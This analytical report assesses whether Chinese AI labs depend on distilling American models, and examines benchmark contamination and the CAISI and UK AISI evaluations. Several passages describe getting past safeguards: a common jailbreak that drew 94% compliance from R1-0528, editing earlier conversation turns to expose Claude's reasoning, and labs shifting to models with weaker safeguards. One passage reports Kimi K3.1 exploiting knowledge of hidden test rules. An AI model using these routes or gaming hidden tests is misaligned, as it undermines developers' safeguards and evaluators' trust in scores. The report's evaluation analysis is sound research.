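Studies disagree about how widely distillation's advantage holds. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as cheaper and notably more effective than reinforcement learning for small models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, even when the students were trained only on the teacher's correct answers. The main teacher in that study had only 14 billion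 parameters, so it may have had little capability to pass on.

Neither result settles what happens with very large models. On V3's base, reinforcement learning alone reached 77.9% in mathematics, higher than any model distilled from R1. To rule out that its base models had picked up reasoning examples from the web, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model released before o1. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reasoning can therefore develop without a teacher. Most of the flagship models in this dispute are larger than V3, so their developers probably need a teacher less than developers of small models do, but a teacher could still save them a lot of chip time.

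### Do the gains extend beyond the teacher's examples?

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) tests whether a student still uses what it learned from its teacher on questions unlike those it trained on, or falls back on its old habits. It feeds the distilled student's answers into both the teacher and the original, undistilled student. A step probably came from the teacher if the teacher gives it a high probability and the original student gives it a low one. Such steps were associated with correct answers, which suggests that the student had learned something it could use on new questions.

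*Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a survey, concludes that distilled models often generalise better than models trained by reinforcement learning, which may adapt too closely to a narrow reward. But the choice of training examples matters. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the kind of reasoning trace used to train a small Qwen model affected its accuracy on the training task differently from its accuracy on other benchmarks. The researchers built those traces from the student's own attempts, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from a stronger model. Still, a higher score on the kind of task a laboratory collected answers for is a poor guide to how much the model improved on other tasks.

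A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which students failed to learn from overly complex reasoning or copied their teacher's flaws.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* also states that distillation caps the student's performance. If so, a laboratory that depends on American models could follow them closely but never lead. None of R1's six distilled students matched R1 on any of five tests when each model had one attempt per problem, but all six were much smaller than R1, so their size may have limited their scores.

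The teacher's accuracy is a firm limit on the student's only if the student trains on all of the teacher's answers. A laboratory that can check the answers can keep only the correct ones. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but it solved 90% at least once in 64 attempts. A student trained on the correct answers can therefore learn from solutions to problems that the teacher sometimes gets wrong.

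While building R1, DeepSeek collected correct answers from an intermediate version and trained V3's base model on them along with other data. The new version solved 33.2% of hard programming problems, compared with 30.4% for the version that wrote the answers, and scored about the same on medium problems. So a student model can outperform a teacher of its own size, although the gain here was small. The method works best in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the result.

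Reinforcement learning can take the student further. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues that a teacher's reasoning can give a model new methods, which it then explores during reinforcement learning. A laboratory with enough chips to do this well must still wait for a teacher model to become available, so dependence on a teacher delays its progress more than it limits how capable its models can become.

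But a lab's delay in matching its rivals doesn't prove that it depends on distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. A lab with less compute would probably trail them even if it never collected answers from their models, because it would still be copying published ideas.

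### Why a student's training cost is misleading

The distilled 32B model also shows how far a cost figure can mislead. DeepSeek's dataset held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion tokens in all, and the student went through it two or three times:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens × 2 to 3 passes ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At V3's speed per chip, that is 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,700 to $4,000. Making the dataset took another $10,000 of chip time. But training the teacher had cost about $5.9 million, including V3's base model but not research. Alibaba had also paid to pre-train the student's base model.

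An estimate of how cheaply the next follower can build a similar model should leave out the teacher's cost, since the teacher already exists. But to measure how efficient a laboratory is on its own, we have to include the cost of getting the same help another way. The low training costs of Chinese models are therefore better evidence that following is cheap than that the laboratories could have led cheaply. Outsiders can't tell how large the correction should be for K3 or V4, because it depends on how much worse the model would have been without a teacher.

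### How much text did the laboratories collect?

If Anthropic's count for Alibaba is right, and an average exchange contained 3,000 tokens, the company collected:

151 million × 3,000 ≈ 0.45 trillion tokens

0.45 trillion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 3% of V3's pre-training data

The length is an assumption. If the exchanges averaged 5,355 tokens, as in DeepSeek's dataset, the share would be 5.5%. At either length, the exchanges could not have replaced pre-training.

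They could still have made a large difference to post-training. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens equaled only 0.03% of V3's pre-training data, yet they produced the gains in R1's students. Pre-training already gives a base model a great deal of knowledge about mathematics and code, and a fairly small number of good examples can train it to use that knowledge step by step. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that small, high-quality datasets are often enough, and that the structure of the reasoning may matter more than whether every statement in it is correct.

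The same assumption of 3,000 tokens gives these totals for Anthropic's September counts:

| Laboratory | Tokens collected | Multiple of the dataset for R1's students |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 453 billion | 105 |
| Moonshot | 69 billion | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 36 billion | 8 |
| Zhipu | 10 billion | 2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 1.2 billion | 0.3 |

The exchange totals don't seem to track performance. Anthropic attributed twelve times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, though over a longer period, but in October DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the Chinese model closest to the American leaders on LiveBench. This is only weak evidence against distillation as an explanation. Four of the five laboratories had more text than it took to train the models distilled from R1, so collecting more may have helped little. The laboratories also differ in compute, staff and release dates, any of which could hide the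 effect.

Anthropic's counts also leave out the conversation logs that laboratories buy from resellers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that some resellers charge for a frontier model but pass requests to a cheaper one. Some text in these logs may therefore not come from Claude.

The cost of generating the text was a small part of what Alibaba would have saved. At the $0.30 per million tokens implied by DeepSeek's serving figures, Alibaba could have generated 0.45 trillion tokens with a model like R1 for about $136,000. A collector takes the risk of using fake accounts because the teacher is better than the models it can run itself, so it has less to gain as its own models improve.

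This is partly why some analysts think people exaggerate the effect of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls frontier models' outputs an efficient way to start a model reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs". Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. Both could be right, since a model can gain a lot from distillation early on and still owe most of its later progress to its developer's own work.

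### Is Kimi K3's weakness at exploits a mark of distillation?

Kimi K3 did well on public tests. But in a joint evaluation by CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it scored less than half as high as the leading American models at developing exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain little on the subject. The evaluators tested the American models with their safeguards off, so they measured abilities that someone collecting answers could hardly have accessed.

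Ordinary lag could produce the same profile. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and K3's results fit that estimate. A model that is six months behind will look nearly level on a public test that most good models already do well on, but much further behind on tasks that only the newest models can do. American companies may also have trained their models specifically on security work, or Moonshot may have concentrated on the skills that public benchmarks measure.

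Anthropic's own research also points the other way. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about the subject, because general reasoning carries over. If that is true, filtered answers should have helped K3 with exploits as well, although perhaps not enough to catch up. Anthropic has an interest in showing that distillation is dangerous, but its finding makes the profile harder to use as evidence, because strong and weak cyber skills could then both be read as signs of distillation.

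How much Anthropic's filters withheld from Moonshot also depends on which Claude model it used. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable, which has the strictest cyber safeguards of Anthropic's generally available models. But according to Anthropic's September report, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, and the only attempt to distill Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable's cyber skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. If Moonshot learned mainly from Opus, the filters would have withheld less from it.

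Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, offers a better test because Anthropic says the company was collecting answers to security problems before releasing it. If GLM-5.2 was weak at exploits because Zhipu lacked those answers, GLM-5.3 should have improved much more at exploits than at ordinary programming.

Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the architecture, according to The Business Times. Outsiders can check part of this by training small models with and without K3's design on the same data. If the design helped, that would support Moonshot's claim to have improved its method, but it wouldn't rule out distillation, since a company can change a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers.

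### The delays of November 2026

What happens when the laboratories lose access to American models can show how much they depend on them. In 2026, American companies made their models harder to distil. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning.

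In late November, a source told Reuters that the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay of GLM-5.5, from Z.ai (Zhipu). A source also said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

If the sources are right that losing Claude's and GPT's answers hurt the laboratories, then the laboratories had benefited from them. But the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Each claim about the effect of the safeguards comes from one unnamed person, and outsiders can't tell whether that person worked on the training data or was repeating an internal explanation. In addition, GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, and its training was apparently unfinished. A laboratory could easily miss its target date for a model that size for reasons unrelated to distillation.

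The new American rule on renting chips abroad came into force in the same month, so from now on its effects will be hard to separate from those of the safeguards. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback that hurt independent laboratories most. Moonshot and Z.ai are independent, so the reported delays fit that prediction. But a chip shortage would also hurt them more than it would hurt Alibaba, which has its own cloud business.

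The safeguards also did not cut the laboratories off completely. They still had the answers they had already collected, so the full effect may appear only in later models. They could also learn from other models, since, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*, the best open-weight models are now strong enough that developers can distill from them instead of Claude or GPT. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November and says that a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match others with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm that, Z.ai was still making progress while the safeguards were in place.

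DeepSeek's next releases should be more informative than Moonshot's or Z.ai's. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the rental rule should affect it less, but Anthropic's safeguards apply to it equally. If DeepSeek also slows down, the safeguards become a more likely cause. If only the laboratories that rent chips abroad slow down, the chip shortage is the better explanation.

Kimi K4's writing style could help as well. If it resembles Gemini's more than Claude's, Moonshot may have changed teacher models, as Reuters' source said. If K4 improves greatly without resembling any American model, that would be some evidence that Moonshot no longer needs to distill from one.

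## Benchmark contamination and selective reporting

Much of the argument about distillation relies on benchmark scores, as do most claims that one laboratory has caught up with another. The laboratories measure and publish many of these scores themselves, and a score can overstate a model's ability even when nobody has lied.

The best-known cause is contamination, where test questions or close copies end up in the training data. This can happen by accident because many benchmarks are on public websites. A laboratory can also train on large numbers of new examples in the style of the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) calls this targeted practice "benchmaxxing" and training on the test questions themselves "benchleaking". Unlike memorising an answer, which helps with only one question, targeted practice may teach a real skill, though often a narrow one.

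A laboratory can also choose which tests to report. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which scores higher on each of 20 tests. Each will lead on about ten, and either laboratory could appear to be ahead by truthfully reporting only those ten. On the tests DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 looked about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, found it closer to one released eight months earlier.

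Generous test settings also raise scores. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt will solve about half of them if it gets one attempt, and about 94% if it gets four and only one has to succeed. The format of the prompt also affects scores. Alibaba's small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 when it received the problems alone, and 50.6% when they were in its official chat format.

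### How testers look for contamination

Testers can give a model the first part of a benchmark question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, the question was probably in its training data. Testers can also rewrite public questions, for instance by changing one requirement, and check whether the score falls. It should fall less for a model that can solve the problems than for one that has memorized the old answers.

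Another approach is to use questions written after the model's training data were collected. AIME, the American high-school competition on which DeepSeek tested R1, supplies 30 new problems a year. New questions can still resemble old ones, and researchers found that problems similar to several from AIME 2025 were online before the contest. Fresh questions also help only if people use them. SWE-bench-Live adds new programming tasks every month, but Moonshot's *Kimi-Dev* (2025), published in September, used tasks from October 2024 to March 2025.

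Finally, testers can keep the questions private. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares twenty models on company-report questions that had stayed off the web until publication. It also compares models with earlier and later training cut-offs, because leaked questions should help only the later ones. Private questions may not stay private for long, because testers have to send them to the maker of any closed model they test. They can run open-weight models on their own machines.

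None of these methods is very sensitive. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that statistical signs of exposure can be weak in modern models, and that small changes in wording can change the result.

### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

In 2025, researchers noticed that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's scores on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Meta's Llama. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might already have been trained on the tests, so that almost any further training prompted it to recall the answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that even bad training helped.

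They cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text, had the model continue, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. These are the results with the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

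The last two tests are newer than Qwen2.5. The mathematics model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On AIME 2024, it averaged 18.3% over 16 attempts per problem when given the whole problem, and 14.2% when given the first 40%. On AIME 2025, the averages were 6.9% and 0%.

To test the other explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. If mathematical strength had caused the earlier gains, bad rewards should have helped here too. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination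 was the main cause of those gains, and advised researchers to use clean tests and several families of models.

They did not conclude that Qwen2.5 was bad at mathematics. Even when trained with correct rewards, Llama never beat its own best-of-16 score on the arithmetic, so Qwen2.5 was probably the stronger model. They also did not measure how many points contamination had added to Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score, and the model might have solved the problems it could recite even if it had never seen them before.

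Later work mostly supports the finding. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such conflicting training results to how well a model already suits the task. It also found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete many mathematics problems but none from three kinds of logic task.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with wrong rewards. The model became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama got worse on both measures. The researchers could raise or lower scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in the middle layers. Two of the eight researchers work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so reports of this contamination don't come only from Qwen's rivals.

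Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried the completion test on seven models and found many false alarms when only a few words were missing. Given 80% of the text, the models exactly completed 8.6% of AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, partly because many such problems end with a stock request like "Find m+n". Given 40% or 60%, they completed none, so the 54.6% result for MATH-500 is unlikely to be a false alarm of this kind. Anand also counted the problems that one model could largely complete and models from other families mostly could not. These made up 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and no more than 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

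The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek built one of R1's distilled students on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500, but the student completed only 2.6%. Wu and colleagues report a similar contrast in Alibaba's next generation, where the base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32% of the problems and the finished version 5.8%. Later training seems to suppress the recitation, but Anand suggests that a model may still benefit from having seen the questions. A clean result for a finished model is therefore weak evidence against contamination, and outsiders can test only the finished versions of GPT and Claude.

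DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which beat GPT-4o on AIME 2024, was also built on Qwen2.5-Math, so part of its score may have come from memorization.

### Chinese models of 2026

Qin and colleagues used a stricter test in November 2026. They gave base models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote further questions from the same benchmark, in order, with the correct answers. One even reproduced a typo from the original. None of this text was in the prompt, so it is very hard to explain without prior exposure to the benchmark.

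The amount differed greatly between four Chinese models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every reproduced question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average after the penalty |
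|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. The penalty is too harsh to be an estimate of ability, though, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the questions it had seen. Dividing ERNIE's remaining points by the share of questions it did not reproduce gives its score on those questions alone:

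OpenBookQA (science): 14.2 ÷ 14.6 ≈ 97%, compared with 98.6% on the whole test

GSM8K (school mathematics): 17.2 ÷ 19.9 ≈ 86%, compared with 91.2% on the whole test

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it did not recite. Those questions may also have been in its training data, or ERNIE may have been able to solve most of both tests. The effect of contamination on its average is between zero and about 17 points, and this experiment can't narrow that range much.

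The evidence about finished models is less direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks to carry out on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. Qin and colleagues, repeating an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, found that on 9 of 63 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor K3 did so on one. In a music task, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. That could have been an informed guess, since many textbooks give standard ranges. But Schaeffer and Räuker had found that K3.1 kept applying a rule from the hidden tests after they edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as a guess.

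Qin and colleagues tested no American base models. The leading American laboratories don't publish the base versions of their flagship models, so outsiders can't run the same experiment on them.

### American models and SWE-bench Verified

American models have seen test material too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

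OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

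The audit also found many faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for features that were not in the problem description. One imported a function by a name that could not be inferred from the description.

Prior exposure helps a model more when tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements the problem doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it had memorized the required feature from the software's release notes. It could have learned this from ordinary documentation without seeing the benchmark. Those 31 problems account for about 6 percentage points on the benchmark, as much as the best score rose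 over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, which makes the finding more credible. But it did not publish how much of the test each model had been exposed to, and it tested no Chinese models. The audit therefore shows that exposure is common among American models, but not whether they gained more from it than Chinese models did. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

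OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, which raises scores even without contamination.

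### When contamination distorts a comparison

Suppose that models A and B can each solve 60% of a test's questions by their own ability. A has seen none of the questions. B has seen 20% of them and remembers every answer:

Score of A = 60%

Score of B = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%

B appears to be 8 points better. The size of this false lead depends on how much more of the test B has seen and on how many of those questions it could have solved anyway:

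| True ability of both | Seen by A | Seen by B | Score of A | Score of B | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 68% | 68% | None |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

If both models were trained on the same share of the test questions, both scores are too high and any real gap between them shrinks, but neither model gains a false lead. Models that would score 70% and 60% without contamination would score 76% and 68% if each had been trained on 20% of the questions, so a 10-point gap would look like 8.

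Small differences in exposure to benchmark questions matter most when scores are close. On LiveBench in October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 2.3 points behind Anthropic's best model. If V4.1 Flash had seen 10% of the questions and Anthropic's model none, the real gap would have been about 4.4 points. If the exposure had been the other way around, the real gap would have been about half a point. Anyone discounting a Chinese model's score for contamination therefore needs evidence about the American model too.

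Chinese models' scores also don't all need the same discount. ERNIE led DeepSeek's base model by 7 points in the original averages but trailed it by 8 after the penalty.

### Why scores fall on unseen tests

A model that does well on public tests but much worse on private ones may have seen the public questions, or the private tests may just be harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 72.2% on MATH-500 to 7% on LiveMathBench, a newer test. The finished version of Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 43.6% to 3%, although its base model had shown little sign of having seen MATH-500. Much of Qwen's fall must therefore come from LiveMathBench being harder.

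The private test may also measure a different skill. Programming benchmarks range from repairing a single fault to translating a whole program into another language, and a lab may have trained its model mainly for one of these tasks. When Moonshot's researchers tested models on unfamiliar coding tasks, some training methods gave less of an advantage, and *Kimi-Dev* suggests that differences between the kinds of task could be the reason. A lower private score for this reason is useful to customers, but it isn't evidence of contamination.

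Agent software is another possible cause. In most coding tests, this software lets the model read files, run commands and try again. A model does best with the tools and instructions its developer used in training. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and the number of tokens it allows. One way to reduce the problem, described in *SWE-rebench* (2025), is to run every model five times with the same agent software, though that software may still suit some models better than others.

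Rewriting familiar tasks keeps the subject and the software the same, so it removes most of these alternatives. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 coding tasks and on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks might still be harder. The two drops are also too similar to show that one model depended more on familiarity than the other. Running leading American models on both versions with the same software would show whether the Chinese models lose more.

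## Government evaluations of Chinese models

Two government bodies, CAISI (part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) and UK AISI, test Chinese models and publish the results. Both run Chinese and American models on the same tasks and keep some of their tasks private.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, and the best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more.

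The evaluation also covered security and censorship. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This difference matters to a company choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of how close DeepSeek was to the frontier.

In December CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published these scores, in per cent:

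| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
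| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits most of the benchmark results, though K2 Thinking's CVE-Bench score was 14 points higher than V3.1's. K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. It did worse than both on the cyber and software tasks, which require a model to work as an agent.

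### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the released weights on cloud-based H200 and B200 chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. The results therefore did not depend on DeepSeek's own service, which Anthropic alleges used Claude to answer some customers' requests.

To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI repeated one of the tests DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, and got the score DeepSeek had reported. But GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so the check was weaker for agent tasks, where the choice of tools and instructions also matters.

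| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
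| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated capability, in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

PortBench, which CAISI had kept entirely private, requires a model to rewrite a working command-line program in another language. The publisher of ARC-AGI-2 calls its tasks semi-private because a few outside companies may have seen them. CAISI ran V4 on only a subset of the cyber challenges and estimated the full score from those.

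V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public test, but was far behind on PortBench, a private one. This gap isn't good evidence that V4 had memorised the public tests, because any weaker model can be expected to show a similar pattern when some tests are nearly too easy and others are hard. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile, with 87% on GPQA-Diamond and 41% on PortBench. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI later described as public.

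V4 matched the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but on CAISI's selection it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

### How item response theory turns scores into a lag

CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. In CAISI's version the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance *p* of solving the task is:

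p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are simpler:

p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models, A and B, attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

odds of A ÷ odds of B = e^(θ of A − θ of B)

A computer then finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the method estimates the difficulty of every task, it can compare models that weren't all tested on the same tasks. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for its chart of progress over time and gave each of the five domains equal weight.

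It reports capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. For GPT-5.5 and V4:

(1260 − 800) ÷ 400 = 1.15

10^1.15 ≈ 14

So on any given task GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times V4's odds of success. Each estimate has a margin of error of 28 points, which gives a range of roughly 11 to 18 times. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the task is for V4:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
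|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The scores on PortBench, 44% and 78%, differ by a factor of only 4.5 in odds, but averaging over easy and hard tasks understates the difference. Suppose that V4 had a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 10% chance on each task in the other half, and that GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times higher on every task. V4 would average 50% and GPT-5.5 would average 80%, a factor of only about four in odds.

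The formula also assumes that a model's advantage over another is equally large on every kind of task, and V4's results don't fit this well. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on PUMaC and was only five points behind on FrontierScience, but it solved less than half as many of the cyber challenges. Its overall score therefore depends on the mix of domains, and would have been much closer to the frontier on science and mathematics alone and further from it on cyber tasks alone.

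CAISI converted points to months by plotting capability against release date and fitting a line through each country's leading models. If American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, V4's 28-point margin of error is equivalent to only about half a month. The choice of tests matters far more than this statistical error, since DeepSeek's selection and CAISI's give estimates six months apart.

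A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were at V4's level, not how large the gap is now. Opus 4.6 had 999 points in February 2026, about 200 more than GPT-5 had in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 added another 261 in about two months. A company that stayed exactly eight months behind would have fallen much further behind in points that spring. V4's maker could also take longer or shorter than the lag to reach GPT-5.5's level.

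### The cost comparison with GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI also found that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI used the developers' list prices and counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

| Price per million tokens | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
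| Input from the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs over twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, which probably helps it on long agent tasks.

GPT-5.4 mini is a debatable reference for V4's cost because CAISI's selection method excluded the American models that would make V4 look cheapest. CAISI removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini and excluded even GPT-5, which CAISI considered about as capable as V4.

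UK AISI got a very different result when it compared V4-Pro with another model, Opus 4.5, which had performed about as well on the institute's cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. Part of the difference from CAISI's result comes from timing. UK AISI put a V4-Pro run of 100 million tokens at $1.19, but at the prices CAISI used, it would have cost at least $1.45 even if every token had come from the cache. DeepSeek must therefore have cut its prices between the two evaluations.

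CAISI's choice makes sense for a customer who wants the cheapest model of about V4's ability, but it is a poor guide to how DeepSeek's prices compare with those of American companies in general. CAISI's conclusion has also changed. In September 2025, it found an American model that performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average.

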